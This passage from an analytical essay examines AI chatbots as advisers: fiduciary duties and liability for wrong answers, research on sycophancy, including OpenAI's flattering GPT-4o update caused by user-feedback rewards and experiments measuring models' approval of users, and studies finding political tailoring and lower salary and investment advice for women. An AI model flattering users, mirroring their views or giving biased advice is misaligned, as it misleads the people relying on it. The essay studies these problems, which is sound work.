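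Lange takes this difference seriously. Fiduciaries must eliminate a conflict of interest if they can, neutralise it if they cannot, and otherwise stop the conflicted activity. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but when a company trains a model partly on whether users come back, its interest influences the advice itself, and engineers do not yet have a reliable way to remove that influence. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the model, with independent reviews and records of decisions. If such measures fail, the company must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thereby concedes much of the critics' point, since some companies would have to give up their business model to comply.

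Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of platforms and lead people to give up on stronger regulation. Zuckerberg's apparent endorsement does little to ease that fear. Lange responds by limiting the duties to long-term use of AI assistants and presenting them as an addition to regulation and competition policy. Whether legislators would treat them that way is a political question that a careful definition won't settle.

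### Who answers for a wrong answer

Suppose the chatbot falsely tells the man with the pension that his wife will keep her half if he accepts the offer, and he accepts. He asked the question, the model wrote the answer, and the provider says in its terms that users should not rely on the model's answers.

He bears some responsibility if he ignored a clear warning or could have found the rule on the first page of the scheme's booklet. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes adds much less to his responsibility. *Caveat Lector* (2024) predicts that most users will ignore both the small disclaimer under ChatGPT's text box and the contractual ban on using the model for legal or health advice. Telling people to check is also least useful to those who most need advice, because someone who knew how to check the rule might not have asked the chatbot.

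Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a chatbot tells someone. If a voice assistant wrongly says that the sun is shining, its maker is responsible for the product in general but does not owe the user an apology for that sentence. The maker could not predict the sentence, and the assistant is still learning from its owner. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by treating the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for the company. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no clear principal to speak for, because no person decided to say what it wrote.

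Löhr's argument works better for the weather than for the pension. An employer cannot predict every sentence its call-centre staff will say, but is still responsible for what they tell customers. The excuse that the assistant is still learning is also weak when most users share one model that the provider trained. And providers can predict roughly how many errors a model will make. If one pension answer in a thousand contained a damaging invention and a million people asked, about a thousand of them would get one. The provider would have known that approximate number when it released the model, though not who would be affected. Löhr accepts that a company is liable for a defective product, and a predictable rate of damaging inventions looks like a defect.

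Lange adds that a company can make a binding commitment through the design of its product, even if it disclaims that commitment in its contract. A provider that builds something that sounds like a pension adviser cannot easily rely on its terms to deny giving pension advice.

People may also blame the wrong person. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for claims they had no means of checking. A junior employee who has to approve hundreds of AI-written letters a day is convenient to blame, but her employer decided to use the system that way.

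A human adviser who discovered her mistake would phone the man, perhaps in time to stop the transfer. A provider could similarly find and tell everyone who received the false rule. To do that, it would have to keep and search their conversations, which many of them would not want.

### Casual conversation

Much of what people type to a chatbot is not like a consultation. In another of Habgood-Coote's examples, Zahir complains about a colleague when he gets home and is annoyed when Marta suggests solutions, because he only wants to vent. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* notes that people who ask for moral advice often want intimacy more than instruction. Duncan (2025) points out in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that we let friends offer advice and hard truths that we might resent from an acquaintance. We also don't expect friends to disclose conflicts of interest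 before recommending a film, and it would be tiresome if a chatbot did.

The stakes may also be lower than talk of trustees implies. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred a chatbot's advice to a person's, but made much the same donations as people who had received no advice. However, the study covered only one decision about giving money away, so it may not tell us much about advice on a pension.

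Lange responds by making the duties stricter for systems built for companionship or sensitive advice, systems that encourage people to disclose a lot, and systems designed for long use. A tool for a single session encourages less reliance. But a general assistant with custom instructions and months of personal context meets all three conditions, so the stricter duties would cover a great many ordinary users. It might be better to adjust the duties to the question as well, since the same person may ask about a film and a pension within five minutes.

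The other worry is that the duties would encourage the trust they are supposed to regulate. Aguirre and colleagues welcome the prospect that people will share more with an assistant they trust, because it can then serve them better. But this is good for users only if the assistant deserves their trust. Patients can rely on a doctor's duties partly because doctors have to qualify and can lose their licence. If a chatbot company called itself a fiduciary without comparable checks, users would share private information with it before it had earned their trust. Lange warns that companies may claim to comply while leaving the conflict of interest in place.

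But many people already trust chatbots, as the Opinium poll suggests. A law could impose an adviser's duties on providers and also forbid them to advertise their chatbots as trusted advisers. Such a law would fit awkwardly with Lange's account, in which the duties come from how a system presents itself. On that account, the duties to users would be weaker for a chatbot with a colder manner, even if users relied on it just as much.

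## Does agreeable advice push people further the way they already lean?

Chatbots often tell people what they hope to hear, which is a failure of candour, but the effect on those people is less clear. If the accounts clerk already leans towards resigning, a model that agrees with her might make her more certain and more reckless. But the same reply might also mention her notice period and savings, which could leave her more cautious. Recent experiments have found effects in both directions, partly because they compared flattering advice with different alternatives.

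### How training rewards agreement

Preference training can reward flattery, because people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

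OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change, together with others involving memory and more recent data, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

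As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose a frank answer to the clerk scores 0.30 higher than a flattering one on the combined reward, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.12. Any one change alone leaves the frank answer 0.18 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.06 ahead.

OpenAI also tested the combined model, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

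This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. Several things changed at once, so the assessment can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But the episode shows that a provider can make its model much more flattering without meaning to, and that asking users whether they like the result may not reveal the problem.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March, measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, a Claude, a Gemini and seven models with downloadable weights. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

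- 3,027 general requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that they were.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

For the first and third sets, another language model judged whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. The researchers then calculated

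endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On the general requests, people's replies had an endorsement rate of 39%, while the models averaged about 87%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit quarrels. On the harmful actions, for which there was no human comparison, the models approved 47% of the time.

The press widely repeated the paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, reported that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm someone's view. But the figure must be a gap of 49 percentage points, because Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes it as an average over the general requests and the Reddit quarrels, where the gaps were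 48 and 51 points. A 49% increase on the human rate of 39% for general requests would give only 58%, and a percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero.

That zero comes from the choice of posts, so the 51% does not describe quarrels in general. The endorsement rate also excludes replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. For the median model, only 885 replies to the general requests counted. The 87% therefore describes how often models approved of the user's action when they explicitly judged it. The human replies were not necessarily right either, since popular comments on Reddit can be harsh. Still, politeness does not easily explain why the models approved of people whom the forum had condemned.

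The approval is often indirect. One user asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A reader could easily mistake this for a balanced assessment.

Most of the 11 models are now old, but newer ones also lean towards the user. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, the writer described a decision and said which way they were leaning. Every model gave, on average, more reasons for that option than against it. This tendency has not clearly strengthened or weakened since 2024. The researchers scored only the first reply, so they could not tell whether the models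 would give way later in a conversation.

### Experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test the effects of this approval. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels where Reddit users had found the poster at fault. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

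Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how the agreeable reply changed the average ratings, compared with the critical one.

| Experiment | "I was in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
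| Imagined quarrel, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their letters to the other person, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. Neither a warm tone nor the label made a detectable difference to either rating, although people who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less.

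The agreeable chatbot rarely brought up the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these results. If the clerk asks who was wrong in a quarrel with her manager, and the reply never considers the manager's side, she has less reason to reconsider.

All these differences are between an agreeable adviser and a disapproving one. For the live chat, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). There was no group without a chatbot and no group with a neutral one. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

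In the live chat, the average rating for being in the right was roughly 5.2 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. The experiment can't show how much each chatbot contributed to this difference. The agreeable chatbot caused all of it if people who had talked to no one would have averaged 4.2, but if they would have averaged 5.2, the critical one caused all of it by making people doubt themselves. Both chatbots contributed if the average would have been in between.

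It is also unclear which participants ended up with the better view of their own conflicts. For the imagined conflicts, Reddit's verdict gave a rough standard for who was in the wrong. The real conflicts were chosen to be ambiguous, and the critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove of whatever the person had done, so it may have made some people more willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

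### Experiments on thirty other decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing group. In March 2026 they gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from 30 that economists and other social scientists often study. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's values or willingness to take risks, such as how much money to give a stranger or put into a stock fund. Many involved real payments.

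Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases, they then decided without help. In another third, they first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In the rest, they talked to a version of the chatbot that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they already lean, the final decisions of these two groups should be further apart after a chat than without one.

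Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the person's leaning. Yet three minutes of its advice brought the two groups' decisions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the 1.03 or so that separated them without a chatbot. People on both sides moved towards the middle by about the same amount.

The researchers had asked 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, what a sycophantic chatbot would do in this experiment. About 82% predicted it would push the groups apart, and only 10% predicted it would bring them together by as much as it did. The questionnaire had drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

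The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, though the evidence was reasonably strong in only ten. Only the decision about how much to pay for two bags of coffee showed any real sign of divergence. Moral decisions did not differ detectably from the rest. On questions with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

The extra instruction made the chatbot more one-sided, with 77% of its considerations supporting the person's side. This removed nearly all the convergence, leaving decisions about as far apart as they were without a chatbot, but no further. On questions with no correct answer, people who used this version were also more confident in their choice than people who used the ordinary one. They gained confidence, but their choices were on average where they would have been without advice.

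### Allowing for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a simple model, in which a chatbot has some real information but shades its advice towards the user's leaning. A user who expects this can subtract the shading before she weighs the advice against her own view. In numbers,

decision = (1 − w) × own view + w × (advice − expected slant)

where w is the weight she gives to the advice, and a slant is positive or negative according to the direction in which she leans.

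Suppose two people are deciding what share of their savings to put into a stock fund. One leans towards 70% and the other towards 30%, so they start 40 points apart. The chatbot's honest estimate is 50% for both, and both give equal weight to its advice and their own view (w = 0.5). If the chatbot slants its advice 10 points towards each person's leaning, it recommends 60% to the first and 40% to the second. If both expect exactly this slant, they correct for it to recover the 50% estimate, then settle on 60% and 40%, which halves the gap.

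| Actual slant | Slant they expect | First saver decides | Second saver decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 75% | 25% | 50 |

Only the unexpected part of the slant distorts a decision, and the distortion is that part multiplied by w. In the second row the savers miss 10 points of slant, so each ends up 5 points from where a better-informed person would be. The general formula is

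change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

The third row resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot. That chatbot was more one-sided than people were used to, and their decisions stayed about as far apart as before.

Convergence is poor evidence that people see through flattery, because the two savers in the second row do not expect any and still move closer together. Even slanted advice contains some information that neither had. In this example, they would move apart only if the unexpected slant were more than 20 points, half the original gap.

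Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, as they would if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But the frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the advice more weight.

A slant can also be harder to remove in practice than in the model, even when the person expects it. If a chatbot leaves out the one fact that would have changed the clerk's mind, she can know that chatbots flatter people and still not know what is missing. Batista and Griffiths examine this kind of selection in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). In their analysis, a perfectly rational person who receives examples chosen to fit her own theory, but treats them as a fair sample, becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth.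 In their experiment, based on a classic puzzle, people tried to work out the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Those who worked with an ordinary GPT model became, on average, 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third.

The model of the two savers also assumes that the chatbot has information that didn't come from them. This is plausible for stock funds, where it can draw on decades of returns. But in a quarrel, nearly all its information comes from one side. If the clerk and her manager each describe the same argument to a chatbot, its honest estimates may be quite different. Even if they both corrected for flattery, each would be left with a judgement based on their own story.

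Even if users learn to discount the slant and decide better, such advice still lacks the candour that an adviser owes.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Both found that a more agreeable chatbot leaves people closer to where they started than a less agreeable one does. They differ on what would have happened without a chatbot, and only Conlon and Schwardmann measured that. (The choice of comparison also mattered in the trials of social media feeds, where switching an algorithm on had effects that switching it off did not reverse.)

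Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They gave 1,099 people conflict scenarios and compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, rather than with a critical one as Cheng and colleagues had. After a single conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one had. This suggests that the critical chatbot caused a good part of Cheng and colleagues' effect. It doesn't prove it, because people can blame someone else without thinking themselves in the right, and can do either and still apologise.

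The studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, often with money at stake, while Cheng and colleagues mostly recorded how people felt about themselves and what they said they would do. A reply can make the clerk feel entirely justified without affecting whether she resigns.

The effect of agreeable advice probably also depends on the task. People usually have less pride at stake in how they divide their savings than in a quarrel with a sister. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Anthropic's analysis of real conversations found sycophantic behaviour most often in relationship advice. Conlon and Schwardmann studied moral decisions involving strangers and small sums, and they accept that flattery may have stronger effects on questions closer to a person's identity.

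Politics is one such area. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about divisive issues such as gun control and abortion. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. However, Conlon and Schwardmann report that the study's standard models, which were not instructed to agree or disagree, had no effect on attitudes. This makes the study's results closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's own than its title suggests.

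Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann's data show a similar pattern. The share of arguments on the person's side predicted decisions better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. A provider could therefore remove the compliments, or a user could learn to ignore them, without addressing the more influential problem of one-sided arguments.

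Together, these results suggest that an ordinary chatbot does not usually push people further the way they already lean, at least when it has information that they lack. A chatbot built to agree can push them further on political questions, and perhaps in quarrels. To find out whether ordinary chatbots do this in quarrels, researchers would need to compare people who talk to one about a real quarrel and people who talk to no one about theirs.

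### Several weeks of agreement

A single conversation may also be too short to show the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. One group talked to no AI, and the others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, all based on GPT-4o. The suggested topics involved doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that approval could cause harm.

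The sycophantic group's certainty in their views stayed flat or fell slightly, and it was no higher than the neutral group's. If agreement built on itself, their certainty should have risen steadily. They were also no less intellectually humble, meaning no less ready to accept that they might be wrong. But they did report stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice.

The main changes were in how participants felt about contact with other people. On average, participants still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real social contact (5.51 against 5.70), though it spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people came to judge their friends against a chatbot that seemed to understand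 them without effort. The differences are small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow, level off or fade.

In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made participants feel more strongly that they had talked the problem through, and they expected that making someone close to them understand would take more effort. This matters because a friend who knows both sides of a quarrel is well placed to correct a flattering answer. If the clerk feels she has discussed her resignation enough, she may never mention it to the colleague who knows that her manager is leaving in June.

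### Whether people want to be flattered

Slanted advice is hard to avoid if people don't recognise it. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, similar shares of participants spontaneously described the agreeable and critical chatbots as objective or fair (7% and 8%). *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users rarely noticed sycophancy as it happened. It also cites work in which medical models gave more false information when they deferred to the user.

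Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to fix the problem, because people preferred the agreeable replies that distorted their judgement. Participants rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it. But the comparison was again with a chatbot instructed to disapprove of them, so their preference is unsurprising.

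Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. Just under 55% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

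Conlon and Schwardmann got the opposite result. On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

These findings are consistent if people like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment already flattered people, so the more flattering version gave them more than they wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues removed the validating language from their neutral chatbot, so it gave people less than they were used to. The subject probably matters too, since someone with a failing marriage needs sympathy more than someone estimating a tax bill.

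If so, the market may sustain the present level of flattery without raising it much. None of the 102 models was as one-sided as Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version. Their participants also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by a larger margin than they preferred less flattery to more, so a company may gain more customers from a better model than from a more agreeable one. OpenAI quickly withdrew a model in April 2025, which also suggests that too much flattery can be bad for business, although the users who tried that model before its launch had liked it.

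Companies still choose how agreeable their models are, and this may be easy to change. According to Stanford University, Cheng's team found that a model becomes more critical if it has to begin its answer with "wait a minute". OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode in part by promising to let users choose among several personalities for ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect that this would reduce flattery, because most people who had tried all three chatbots chose the one that agreed with them.

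## Does generated advice divide people, make them alike or treat them unequally?

Advice that looks harmless in a single conversation can cause problems when millions of people take it. It may divide people by giving them different views, make them alike by giving them all the same view, or treat them unequally by giving people in the same position different advice because of who they are. Critics often call all of these "bias", although evidence for one can be evidence against another.

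### One question, four users

Suppose four people with the same experience apply for the same kind of job, and each asks a chatbot what salary to request. Without its advice, Ann and Bob would request £46,000, while Cara and Dan, who are more ambitious, would request £54,000. The table gives invented figures, in thousands of pounds, for their requests after taking the advice.

| | Ann | Bob | Cara | Dan | Gap between ambitious and cautious | Gap between men and women |
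|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 46 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 8 | 0 |
| Advice divides them | 42 | 42 | 58 | 58 | 16 | 0 |
| Advice makes them alike | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice treats them unequally | 44 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 8 | 4 |
| Alike and unequal | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 0 | 4 |

Researchers test for division by checking whether the advice moved people with different initial views further apart. They test for sameness by comparing the spread of everyone's choices with and without advice, and for unequal treatment by changing only the user's identity. In the last row, the range of salaries has shrunk from £8,000 to £4,000, so researchers who measured only the spread would conclude that people had become more alike. They would miss that the women now ask for £4,000 less than the men.

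Sameness is not always a fault. If the job usually pays £50,000, four identical answers are simply correct.

### Political answers that depend on the user

A chatbot can give people different views because they ask different questions, or because the model answers the same question differently for each of them. Sharma and colleagues studied people's questions in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), an early pair of experiments on selective exposure, the habit of looking for information that supports what one already thinks. Searching through a chatbot increased selective exposure and somewhat polarised people's opinions. Both effects were stronger when the chatbot expressed opinions that matched theirs. A chatbot that expressed the opposite opinion did little to reduce either effect, though participants who used it wrote more balanced essays.

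Newer studies test whether the model itself changes its answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) covers 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies, with the user's political identity assigned at random. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user's position, and Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else, while xAI's Grok adapted its answers only to conservatives. All six systems adapted to the user's view on pineapple on pizza, so any restraint on abortion comes from policy rather than an inability to adapt. GPT's behaviour is the most likely to divide people. Gemma treated everyone alike, and Claude and Grok treated users unequally because of their politics.

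*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two reasons for such shifts. If a user writes that she opposes a new tax and the model agrees, it is repeating her opinion. If she mentions only which party she supports, the model has to infer her opinion from a stereotype, and may agree with a view she doesn't hold. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) points out that memory could produce the same effect long after she mentioned her party.

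Giving people different answers does not necessarily change what they believe. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had little effect on users' political views, and Velez notes that few users raise any given political topic. The experiment did not test a chatbot that agreed with users for weeks, but such a chatbot would also have few chances to discuss the subject. The result is less reassuring about personal advice, because people who want advice about their job bring up the subject themselves.

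Conversation can also bring political opponents closer. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot a party and a position on an issue that the participant cared about. Polarisation fell when the combination was unexpected, such as a supporter of the other party who shared the participant's view. There is good evidence that some models give different political answers to different people, but little evidence that this drives people apart. Similarly, research on social media feeds found that changing what people saw often didn't change their opinions.

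### How similar the answers are

The opposite fear is that everyone will get the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. Software turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers a and b is then

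similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the answers have nothing in common. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

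These scores are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, which were generated under settings meant to increase variety. Models seem to repeat themselves, but much less than the original scores suggested.

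It is also unclear whether people would be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors for time from newer models, and about 80% mentioned a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to gather human answers from online workers, but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The wording of the request did matter. When the researchers asked for unexpected imagery, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers they couldn't classify.

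### A simulated lifetime of financial advice

For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people's lives from early adulthood into old age, with job losses, taxes and changing markets. For each year of a simulated life, software picked a prompt written by a participant in a similar position, updated the figures in it and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to save and invest, which the simulated person then saved and invested.

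In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), GPT-5.2's advice was mostly sound. It led almost all the simulated people to build up savings of more than $10,000 by the age of 30, whereas around 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than that. Nearly all the simulated people also invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and moved towards safer investments after 45. But GPT-5.2 advised people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even if they had enough savings, and advised retired people to use up their money too slowly. It also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means buying and selling to restore the intended mix of investments after prices change. A detailed prompt written by the researchers improved the advice on spending but not on rebalancing.

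Much of the advice followed rules of thumb. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were no more than 4% of the person's assets. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave very similar advice, so a second opinion from another chatbot might add little. But when the researchers sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks varied, typically with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

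This sameness would help many people, because the common advice was better than what they were doing. It is less clear that real people's choices are becoming alike, since nobody in the study had to follow the advice. The best evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a three-minute chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The experiment included only one conversation about each decision, so it cannot show whether a population's choices become more alike over several years.

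### Why shared mistakes matter more

Suppose a million people ask for advice, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. On average 10,000 of them will get one, whether they consult one adviser or a million. The number of advisers affects how far the total can stray from that average. Its variance is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of people, p is the chance of a mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two people's mistakes. If the mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 100, so the total almost always falls between 9,700 and 10,300. If everyone gets the same answer from one model (ρ = 1), there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that a million people do. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to nearly 10,000.

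When many people make the same mistake at once, they can do harm that scattered mistakes do not. A household with savings that cuts its spending too sharply after a job loss mainly hurts itself, but if a chatbot advises everyone who loses a job in a recession to do the same, the fall in spending could put other people out of work. A shared mistake may also be harder to notice, because friends who compare their advice will find that they agree. Someone who consults three similar chatbots is much like Nguyen's reader with several copies of one newspaper. But a provider that finds the mistake can correct it for everyone at once, which would be impossible with thousands of separate advisers.

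### Changing only who is asking

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment comes from tests that change only the user's identity in a prompt. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in Denver, varying the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status and repeating each prompt 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. Where the advice differed by sex, the models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women.

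The researchers then combined the identities that had received the highest figures into one persona and those that had received the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. The pair was deliberately extreme, and few people would reveal so much about themselves in one message. But a chatbot with memory could collect the same details over several months.

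Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested newer models and studied advice on other terms as well as salary. In the larger of their two experiments, with 80,000 prompts, only names and pronouns indicated whether the candidate was a man or a woman. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was widest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and narrowest with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. The odds of remote or hybrid work getting a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, while company shares and help with relocation ranked higher for men. None of the prompts mentioned children or a wish for flexible hours.

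A woman who got this advice would have little reason to suspect anything, because remote work is a sensible request and she can't see what the model would have told a man. Employers can compare the terms they offer to men and women, but a job candidate doesn't have that data. The effect on women's careers is still unknown, because Born and colleagues tested what models recommend, not what users do with the advice.

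In the financial study, the prompts that different groups wrote also led to different amounts of wealth:

| Who wrote the prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | Less money in stocks |
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | Less money in stocks |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Less saving |

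To find out how much of the gender difference came from the model, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. In a single round of advice, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 0.96 percentage points lower when a woman had written the prompt, whichever label it carried, and a further 0.54 points lower when the label was "I am a woman", whoever had written it. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from what people wrote and one-third from how the model responded to the label. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* applies this split to the gap in wealth, but the experiment measured only the recommended investments.

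An effect of half a percentage point is far smaller than the random variation between replies to the same prompt. No user could detect it, though it could add up over a lifetime or across millions of users. Race labels had no detectable effect. Companies may train their models more carefully to ignore race than gender, or the models may respond to subtler signs, such as names and dialect, which this experiment didn't test.

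*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) has examples from India in which a man is advised to save at least 10% of his income and a woman to save a small regular amount, even 100 rupees (little more than a dollar). In another pair of examples, the man is advised to keep an emergency fund that covers six months of expenses, and the woman one that covers at least three. A smaller emergency fund is the riskier choice, so the models are not simply steering women towards caution.

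### Relevant tailoring and discrimination

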